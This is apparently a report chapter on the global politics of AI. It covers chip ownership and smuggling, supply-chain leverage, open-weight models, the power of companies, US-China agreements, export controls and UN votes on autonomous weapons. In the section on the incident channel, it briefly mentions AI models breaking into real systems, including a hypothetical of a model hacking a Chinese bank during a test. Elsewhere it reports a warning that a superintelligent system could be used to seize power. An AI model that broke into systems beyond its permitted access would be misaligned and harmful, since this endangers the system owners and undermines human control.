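Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns AI chips by dividing the makers' total sales among buyers, using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI compute, and Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent. To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them into *H100-equivalents*, named after a chip by the American company Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. The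 conversion uses each chip's theoretical top speed, so it may overstate the performance of chips that run slower in practice.

The count by owner leaves out chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number in two ways. One starts from indictments and news reports about nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that went missing or reached smugglers, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each one sells. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records also suggest smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China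 via Malaysia*).

Adding 660,000 smuggled chips would raise China's share of world compute from just over 5 per cent to about 9 per cent, and even the top of the range would raise it only to about 13 per cent. Smuggling may have supplied a third of China's compute, but China still has far less than the United States.

Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres, which American rules generally allow. Epoch AI's count by owner assigns those chips to the companies that rent them out. Counting by location can mislead in other cases. The largest data centre in the United Arab Emirates, now under construction in Abu Dhabi, is a joint venture of the Emirati company G42 with Microsoft and OpenAI, so its chips will not be wholly under Emirati control.

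Any list of data centres would miss a secret military cluster, so the US Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for verified Chinese systems as a minimum. A count of chips sold is more likely to include the chips in such a cluster, unless they were smuggled or Chinese factories made more chips than outsiders think. Public lists of data centres are also far from complete. The sixty or so largest sites, of which China has three, represent only about 27 per cent of the world's AI compute (Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Epoch AI estimates that one Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest site, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

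China does better on measures other than compute. It leads in AI publications, citations and patents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI’s Economic Winners* reports that Chinese organisations employ about 37 per cent of top AI researchers and American ones 32 per cent. China also generates twice as much electricity as the United States. But its six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

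The ranking changes again for adoption, which Ding considers more important than invention. In the second half of 2025 the United Arab Emirates and Singapore had some of the highest shares of people using generative AI, and the United States came twenty-fourth. But this measure counts users, and many people can use chatbots for everyday tasks without changing how their country's industries work.

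### What control of one step is worth

Making an AI chip depends on companies in several countries. US companies such as Nvidia design the chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it, using machines that print tiny patterns on silicon with light and that only the Dutch company ASML can build. South Korean companies supply most of the *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Packaging joins these stacks to the processor. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks memory, packaging and the most advanced processor manufacturing as potential limits on chip production.

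A country that controls one of these steps gains leverage because the others are of little use without it. Huawei, for example, can design AI chips but needs memory from abroad. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. A government that controlled the memory supply could do this much damage to a rival's AI industry even if it had almost no army.

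A country that is refused new chips can keep using its old ones, but it falls behind quickly. Stanford HAI finds that the computing power behind notable AI models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a country with 10 per cent of total compute added none while all other countries increased theirs at that rate, its share would fall to about 3 per cent within a year.

China has leverage of its own because it has about 90 per cent of the rare earths that chipmakers need and supplies more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy (Ruberry (2026), *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*). Nvidia therefore depends on Chinese minerals to make chips that China wants, and both governments have used this dependence in disputes. But Epoch AI modelled a crisis over Taiwan and a break in trade, and found that China was 2.7 times as exposed to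 interruptions in chip supply as the United States.

Leverage of this kind is weaker than it looks, partly because the suppliers need one another. ASML buys its mirrors from Germany and makes its light sources in California. TSMC needs ASML's machines and American design software. Washington has used such dependence to press the Dutch government to limit what ASML sells to China, so the Netherlands does not fully control who gets the machines, despite its monopoly on them.

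A government also may not control the company. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and compares where companies have their headquarters with where the work takes place. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in the chain, but only one of those positions is on Swiss territory. Vietnam has four positions on its territory, but only one is linked to a Vietnamese company. Liu and Turobov stress that neither a company's headquarters nor its work site proves that the government there is in control. For instance, a host government can close a factory without being able to run it or sell its products.

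Using a monopoly to put pressure on customers can also encourage them to find other suppliers. In 2010, during a dispute over islands, China held back rare earths from Japan, which then financed an Australian producer and bought a smaller share of its rare earths from China. But China still dominates the market sixteen years later, so customers may need a very long time to replace a monopoly supplier completely. TSMC's plants in Arizona could reduce American dependence on Taiwan, though for now almost all AI computing power still comes from the company's Taiwanese factories.

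Taiwan also has to survive to use its leverage. China claims the island and spends about 18 times as much on its military as Taiwan does. Some Taiwanese hope that other countries will defend them to protect the supply of chips, an idea they call the "silicon shield". The chip factories could also give an attacker another reason to want the island, although a war would probably shut them down.

Under the five tests, a monopoly on one step gives a state some power to block but little power to draft. The Dutch government could refuse to license a machine until the buyer accepted some condition. It would struggle to make the United States and China adopt a whole code on AI that way, because both could retaliate in other areas. States that control different steps might achieve more together. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* describes "Pax Silica", a partnership on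 AI supply chains whose members include Japan, which makes chipmaking equipment, and Qatar, which invests in data centres. Because the United States leads the partnership, the other members are more likely to use their leverage to support American rules than to form an independent third side.

Some Europeans think owning compute is a better defence. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut off a continent with a meaningful share of the world's AI data centres. This argument is stronger for locally owned data centres. If an American company owns the chips, a European government could seize the building but might lose access to software, repairs and replacement parts. Writing for Americans, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead.

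### How far behind the followers are

Few countries would need their own frontier model if they could download one almost as good. When a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers adjusted during training, anyone with enough chips can run the model without asking permission. The best American models are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer or its commercial partners.

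The best open-weight models come from China and trail the best closed ones by some months. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. A month later it ranked first among open-weight models on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In 2025 the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several tests, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

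Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) also estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years. Some costs have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

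Estimates of how fast AI prices fall depend heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the price of a given level of performance fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year. In another study it cites, the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only about 3-fold on another. The sources agree that existing AI abilities soon become cheap, but they differ on how soon.

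Last year's AI models are good enough for many purposes, such as work in a tax office or a hospital, but an army that relies on them is at a disadvantage when defending its networks against an opponent with this year's models. Developers can also use their best models before releasing them, so the gap between released models may understate how far ahead the leading developers are.

The United States has seven times China's compute, so even if both countries had the same model, it could run roughly seven times as many copies for research, cyberattacks or cyberdefence. Better software also lets the same chips do more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The spread of models therefore narrows the gap in which tasks countries can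 do with AI more than the gap in how much of that work they can do.

Open-weight models also make it harder to attach conditions to the use of AI. An American company can close a foreign ministry's account, but a ministry that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it. As long as Chinese companies publish models this close to the frontier, the United States cannot use access to AI as leverage, as it did with access to its market in 1994. But Chinese companies could stop publishing, and the models they had already released would then be far behind within a year or two.

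### Companies as holders of power

Frontier models, unlike the atomic bombs of 1945, belong to private companies, which also decide when to release them. These companies' spending is comparable to that of states. Epoch AI estimates that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic just under $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of almost $40 billion. That is about as much as Spain spent in 2025 on its armed forces, which have the world's fifteenth-largest military budget. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, roughly five times as much as all Chinese companies together, not counting smuggled chips.

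Private investment in American AI is more than thirty times the federal government's budget for non-defence AI research. Segal puts that budget at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The comparison is uneven because the government figure leaves out military research and the private figure includes spending on products and buildings.

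Money and expertise let the companies make choices that affect everyone. Chesterman observes that a small number of them decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Anthropic, for example, was concerned that its Mythos model could help people carry out cyberattacks, so it chose a group of organisations to receive a preview first and strengthen their defences. Segal quotes the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who argues that large technology companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space. Segal adds that a company that achieved superintelligence could seize power by launching cyberattacks or creating new weapons.

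However, Chesterman also argues that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, essential supplies and the companies themselves. For example, Nvidia, the world's leading designer of AI chips, developed its H20 chip to comply with American limits on sales to China, and Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence, which stopped the sales. It lifted the restriction in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports.

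Governments also decide whether companies can build data centres, which need land, water and a lot of electricity. Unlike software, the power stations that supply them cannot be moved abroad. Some American states have resisted new data centres over living costs, jobs and the environment.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 supports both views. They disagreed about using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Segal calls the declaration an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology firms. The government could hurt the company, but it was also relying on Anthropic's model, Claude, in its operations in Iran.

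The companies do not form a single bloc either. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI relies mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic relies on Google and Amazon. Google is therefore both Anthropic's supplier and its competitor. Epoch AI also finds that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, though their share is growing.

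China's government is more directly involved. It spent an estimated $900 billion on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology over a decade, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so private investment figures understate what China spends on AI. Its policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to pass civilian technology quickly to the armed forces.

Whether AI companies rival states depends on the state. A small country in a dispute with Google could lose services that its schools and businesses need, and it would have few ways to retaliate. The United States can forbid Google to export its technology, and China can keep Google out of the Chinese market. The companies' strength can therefore add to the power of their home governments, as long as those governments know enough to direct it. Segal warns that they often do not, because the leading developers understand their models better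 than regulators do. If officials learn of a dangerous ability only after a developer has published a model's weights, they cannot recall the model.

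## What the United States and China have agreed or imposed

The United States and China together have more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute, but they have agreed on very few rules for AI. They have accepted in writing that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and they have set up a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Neither step limits what the two countries may build or requires anything of other states. The export controls that the United States imposed on its own affect other countries much more.

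### A promise on nuclear weapons, then a hotline

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this point in their separate accounts of the meeting. But the accounts are not a treaty, and neither country could check the other's compliance without seeing its nuclear command software.

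The promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons also required little change from either country. The United States, Britain and France had already made it in 2022, and China had never publicly suggested letting a machine launch its missiles. The promise does not cover AI that warns of an attack or recommends a response, although a president with ten minutes to decide might rely heavily on such a system.

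Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing on the subject, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). They did agree on several other issues, including a general aim of a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" between their countries, according to *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (The White House, 2026).

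By September, fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Xi's visit to Washington (Atlantic Council, *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI*, 2026). This time the talks produced a text. A White House fact sheet announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. The two leaders also agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred term. In their statements, it means AI in general, not the hypothetical technology that researchers call superintelligence.

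China did not immediately comment on the AI communication channel with the United States, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel that Saturday and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

The fact sheet does not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose an American company's model broke into a Chinese bank during a test, much as Claude models broke into real systems in 2026. China might take this for an attack, and a quick American explanation could prevent retaliation. But the company would probably know before the US government did, and nothing in the published text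 obliges either to report it.

The American government has said it does not want the talks to lead to wider rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports.

### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The leaders still disagreed about regulation. Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

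The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a more specific claim on television. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the second, no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. A drone that picked its own targets would break the first rule, but it would comply with the second if a human had ordered the operation.

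No written statement released after the talks contained either version (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Both governments published the 2024 promise, which covers only nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover far more, but so far it is one American official's description of a private conversation. In the same interview, Bessent argued that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

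Some of this may still be put in writing. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026), and the presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

### The "new Yalta"

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi the same day for the first meeting among leaders of the three countries. Journalists had compared it in advance with the Yalta conference of 1945, and Putin encouraged the comparison. He described the three countries as founders of the United Nations who share responsibility for peace, according to Kurtenbach and colleagues.

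The result was a declaration with four points (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)):

- The three countries committed to reforming the United Nations so that it can respond more effectively to global challenges.
- They plan to increase the supply of refined petroleum products.
- They consider state consent and the immunity of state officials to be of "paramount importance", and said that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction.
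- They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and will hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation.

The declaration does not mention AI.

On the first point, the three countries named no reform, and they could not make one alone if it required amending the UN Charter. Two-thirds of UN members must ratify an amendment, so the three would have to persuade Britain and France, either of which could block it, and at least 124 other states.

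They have even less formal power over the International Criminal Court. None of the three belongs to it, and only its members can change its statute. But the passage reveals a common interest, since the court has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest, and the United States opposes its warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's former prime minister. In *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report that Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found this the most interesting part of the declaration. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," Eyal said. Judging by the text, the three wanted an exemption from a rule that other states had written.

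Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in 1985. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and the declaration set no new limits and no date for the dialogue. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Renshaw and Hunnicutt report that Putin conceded that the declaration was not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

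Analysts attribute the thin result to what each leader wanted. Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute told Kurtenbach and colleagues that China's priority was to steer the meeting away from specifics. O'Neill (2026) argues in *Trump Got His Yalta Photograph, But Little Else* that Xi gained by keeping things as they were and Putin just by appearing as an equal. O'Neill, a retired CIA official, is openly scornful of Trump, but the point does not depend on that opinion, because the declaration contains no concessions.

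The leaders at Yalta were also allies about to win a war, with a new organisation to design, while the three in Shenzhen had no common enemy and no collapsed institution to replace. The three disagreed about Ukraine, Iran and Taiwan, none of which appears in the text. Russia's presence may be part of the reason the text also omits AI, since Russia has no frontier model and is not part of the discussions about AI between the United States and China.

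### Chip controls

The most important international rules on AI so far began as an American regulation. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and said it would normally refuse. The regulation also covers these chips when they are made abroad with American software or equipment, so TSMC in Taiwan needs an American licence to make advanced AI chips for a Chinese customer.

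The controls are coercion in China's case, because it never accepted them and is trying to get around them. Their effect on suppliers in other countries is closer to rule-setting as the first section defined it, because American officials decide what the controls require and the suppliers comply.

Even so, the United States needed several attempts and help from other countries to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Its first export controls covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with one another. Nvidia sold China chips that were just as fast but had slower connections, until the Commerce Department changed the limits a year later. Under American pressure, Japan and the Netherlands restricted their own makers of chipmaking machines in 2023. Otherwise, China could have bought from them the equipment that American firms were not allowed to sell.

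In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to extend the system to the whole world. Its *diffusion rule* divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, would be limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A government could double its limit by accepting American security terms. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models.

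The US AI diffusion rule came closer than any other measure to letting a single state write the rules of AI for everyone. It offered access in return for compliance, the method that had worked in the trade talks of 1994. Nvidia opposed it, and the European Commission objected that it split EU members between the rule's first and second groups of countries. The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It argued that the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. That same week, Trump was in the Gulf announcing deals that would bring large numbers of American chips to the region.

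The United States alone decided to withdraw the diffusion rule, since foreign governments had no vote on it. But the stated reasons suggest why such a rule is hard to keep. It would have reduced American companies' sales and placed limits mostly on friendly countries.

China has shown it can delay an American rule. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies already on it. China replied in October with new controls on rare earths which, like American export controls, covered even goods made abroad with small amounts of the country's material. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, Washington put off its rule until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*.

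The two governments described China's side of that bargain differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" current and proposed controls on rare earths. China's commerce ministry announced only that it was suspending the October measures for a year, and its earlier licensing rules stayed in place. Ng reports that the two countries have since extended their wider trade truce to 10 January 2027.

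In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Nearly a year later the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and Bessent said China had ordered few of them, according to AsiaOne. He said China wants to build its own chips and is probably many years behind. Bessent was defending the policy, so he had a reason to describe it that way. But if China does prefer to do without American chips, the United States cannot use chip sales to obtain anything else.

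Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new steps cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power legally. Renshaw and Hunnicutt write that reports of smuggling had already raised doubts about the existing controls. The two presidents did not announce any deal to loosen controls in return for commitments on AI safety, so the talks and the controls have so far remained separate.

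### A group for suppliers and a group for users

The US State Department launched Pax Silica, its partnership on AI supply chains, in December 2025. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed in early 2026. The Netherlands and Taiwan, both essential to making chips, attended the first meeting without signing, Taiwan as a guest.

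Members of Pax Silica say they will cooperate on securing every stage of the supply chain, from minerals to data centres, and on keeping sensitive technology out of the wrong hands. The declaration is not binding and created no body that can outvote a member. Each government has to carry out the group's decisions through its own export and investment laws. The Nuclear Suppliers Group works in a similar way, but its members agreed on common conditions for buyers, while the Pax Silica declaration contains only general aims. Leverage within Pax Silica comes mostly from what the United States can offer or withhold.

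China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, warning that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The organisation would help poorer countries get access to AI and would coordinate national policies and technical standards. China suggested Shanghai as its headquarters and invited interested governments to help design it. The proposal did not name members, set out voting rules or give the organisation any enforcement powers.

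An organisation of this kind could still have influence by setting standards. If many countries built their systems on Chinese open-weight models and agreed on technical standards in Shanghai, foreign companies that wanted to sell to them would have to adapt, without China having to compel anyone. China's control over the content of the standards would depend on the voting rule. If each member had one vote, a coalition of poorer states could outvote China, much as poorer states at the 1948 Havana conference changed the American plan for a trade organisation.

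Pax Silica is mainly for countries that supply chips, minerals or money, whereas China's proposed group appeals to countries that want to use AI but have little of their own. A government with something to offer both groups, such as the United Arab Emirates, can bargain with each. Countries with little to offer either group may get AI cheaply from China, but they will have less influence over the terms.

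| | US–China understandings on AI | US chip controls | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organization (2025 proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | The two governments, often in separate texts | The US Commerce Department | The US State Department, with its partners | China, with governments it invites |
| Who can block | Either government | No foreign state formally; China delayed one rule | No member can stop the others, but each can refuse to act | Undecided |
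| Who is exempt | Other states, which have no duties under them | Close allies, for the most part | States that have not joined | States that do not join |
| Who enforces | Nobody | American officials and courts, with help from allies | Each member, through its own laws | Nobody |
| Who can afford to stay outside | Every other state | China, in part and at a cost, by making its own chips | States that need little American technology or investment | States with other suppliers of AI |

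### A treaty with two members in charge

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft treaty, goes much further than anything the two governments have agreed. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

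The draft would ban training runs that take more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those that take between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so training a new model on that scale would be illegal. Members would also have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at their theoretical top speed, they would perform 10²² calculations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A small hidden cluster could therefore complete a run that needed approval, but would struggle to complete a banned one.

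The Executive Council, made up of the United States and China, would set policy, adopt the budget and approve surprise inspections, and both countries would have to agree to every decision. They would not need any other country's vote, whereas the permanent members of the UN Security Council need the votes of at least four elected members to pass anything.

The United States and China would also have a direct veto over AI training in other countries. Any training run above the lower limit, in any member country, would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site. A Japanese company, for example, would have to show its training code and data to the treaty's technical staff, and either inspector could then refuse permission. Unlike a Security Council veto, which stops the Council from acting, this one would stop a foreign company from training a model.

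The ban would apply to the United States and China too, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let its two drafters keep their weapons. But models trained before the treaty could stay in use, so the countries that already had the best ones would keep an advantage. A country that stayed outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips, and members could impose sanctions on it or, as a last resort, disrupt its projects.

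The drafters base their case for a council of two on who could wreck the agreement. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, another country would reach the same point in perhaps two years. They conclude that both countries have to take part and that the rules have to apply to everyone.

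Their other argument is speed. The computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit would achieve after two years what once took nine times as much computation. A single discovery can bring a similar jump at any time, so the limits would have to fall too. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower them at once, but only for thirty days unless the council approved the change. Two governments might approve a change in that time, but the 191 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, who meet about every five years and work by consensus, could not.

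The objection is that nearly every state would have to follow these rules without a say in them. Other members could join the council's debates only when invited, and could not vote. In 1945 smaller states at least got elected seats on the Security Council and an Assembly where each could speak and vote. The drafters expect almost all states to join anyway, attracted by security and access to AI, or pushed by sanctions if necessary. These states would be the reluctant members Gruber describes, which join because staying out has become worse.

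The precedent they give for the council is also weaker than it looks. They compare it to the "NPT's Board of Governors", presumably meaning the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. That board has 35 members, most of them elected, and can decide by vote. A larger council need not be slow if no single member can block it. But the United States and China would probably refuse to join without a veto, as the great powers did at San Francisco.

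The drafters leave governments to negotiate the council's final membership. They accept that nobody has the political will for such a treaty yet, so they propose starting with small confidence-building steps, which could include the incident channel. But Kratsios's statement suggests that the current American government would resist the later steps.

Taiwan would be in the hardest position. It makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so the treaty could not work without it, but China would not accept it as a member state. The drafters suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would then have to open its chip factories to inspectors without having a vote on the rules, which China could veto.

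## Rules written by larger groups of states

The European Union has written a binding AI law that American companies must follow in Europe, although it has no army and no European company builds a frontier model. Larger groups of states have had less success with the strongest powers. They have outvoted the United States and Russia at the UN several times, but those votes produced only recommendations. When about a hundred states pressed for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons in November 2026, the United States and Russia blocked it.

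### Left out of the main initiatives

In 2024 a UN body checked which countries had joined the seven most important international AI initiatives outside the UN. The seven members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, belonged to all of them, while at least a hundred other states belonged to none, according to Chesterman, who was the body's principal researcher.

The first figure is less striking than it sounds because one of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, which no other country could have joined. The second figure is more informative. Most governments had no part in texts such as the declaration from the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Nearly all these texts were voluntary, so the absent states mainly lost a chance to influence later rules.

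The summits that began at Bletchley have not become a place for making rules either. Several governments set up AI safety institutes after the first one, but within two years Britain and the United States had renamed theirs. Chesterman reports that many attendees of the 2025 Paris summit thought it was more like a trade show. China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain did not.

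### A scientific panel and a yearly dialogue

Governments agreed in September 2024 to create two UN bodies on AI, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue. Chesterman recalls that there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything more ambitious. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the details, and the General Assembly adopted the result without a vote in August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Each year they summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, but they may not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

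The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. Its mandate provided for discussion and a summary by its two chairs, not a negotiated agreement, so the Dialogue gave states no new duties.

In March 2024 the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and that July China led one on helping poorer countries use the technology. The Assembly adopted both by consensus. But the United States later became hostile to such efforts. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members of its AI panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The panel nevertheless includes two Americans, as well as two Chinese experts.

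China has supported the UN's work, which fits its own proposal for a world AI organisation. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a clear difference with the United States by July 2026. But China gives up little by supporting the UN's work, because neither UN body can inspect a data centre or restrict a model.

In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) finds that companies and campaign groups take part in many international discussions of AI, but that states still set the agenda, negotiate commitments and carry them out.

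The panel could still help governments agree on the dangers of AI later, if it is trusted. The UN's climate panel, founded in 1988, published its first report in 1990, and governments signed a climate treaty two years later. Agreement on the dangers of AI would not guarantee action, however.

### The votes on autonomous weapons

*Autonomous weapons* identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The General Assembly has voted on resolutions about them every year since 2023, first in its disarmament committee, where every member has a seat, and then in full session.

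| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Full Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia opposed the resolution in the first committee vote, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Computer Weekly lists China, North Korea, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates as abstaining. The United States voted in favour, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023), but this committed it to very little because the resolution mainly asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views in a report.

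The 2024 resolution went a little further and arranged talks in New York open to all UN members, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The 2025 resolution asked the weapons talks in Geneva to finish their draft with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The United States and Russia were among its five opponents. A year later, 163 states supported another resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

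Small changes in these totals mean little, because many delegations miss votes. The increase from 161 to 166 in late 2024 came from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. These five states had probably been absent in November. The size of the majority and Russia's opposition to it have been stable.

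The American position did change. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that in November 2025 the committee also approved a resolution on military AI in general by 166 to 5, with five abstentions. The United States, which had supported a similar resolution the year before, voted against it, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The American delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology." The resolution only encouraged states to study the subject and arranged three days of informal talks in 2026.

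A separate resolution on AI in nuclear command systems passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. It asked nuclear-armed states to make sure humans keep ultimate control over nuclear weapons. The United States voted no, although it had already promised this in 2022 and again, alongside China, in 2024. It probably objected to the forum more than to the principle. A government that makes a promise alone or with one rival can decide for itself what the promise requires, whereas a UN process would let nearly two hundred other states discuss its nuclear systems.

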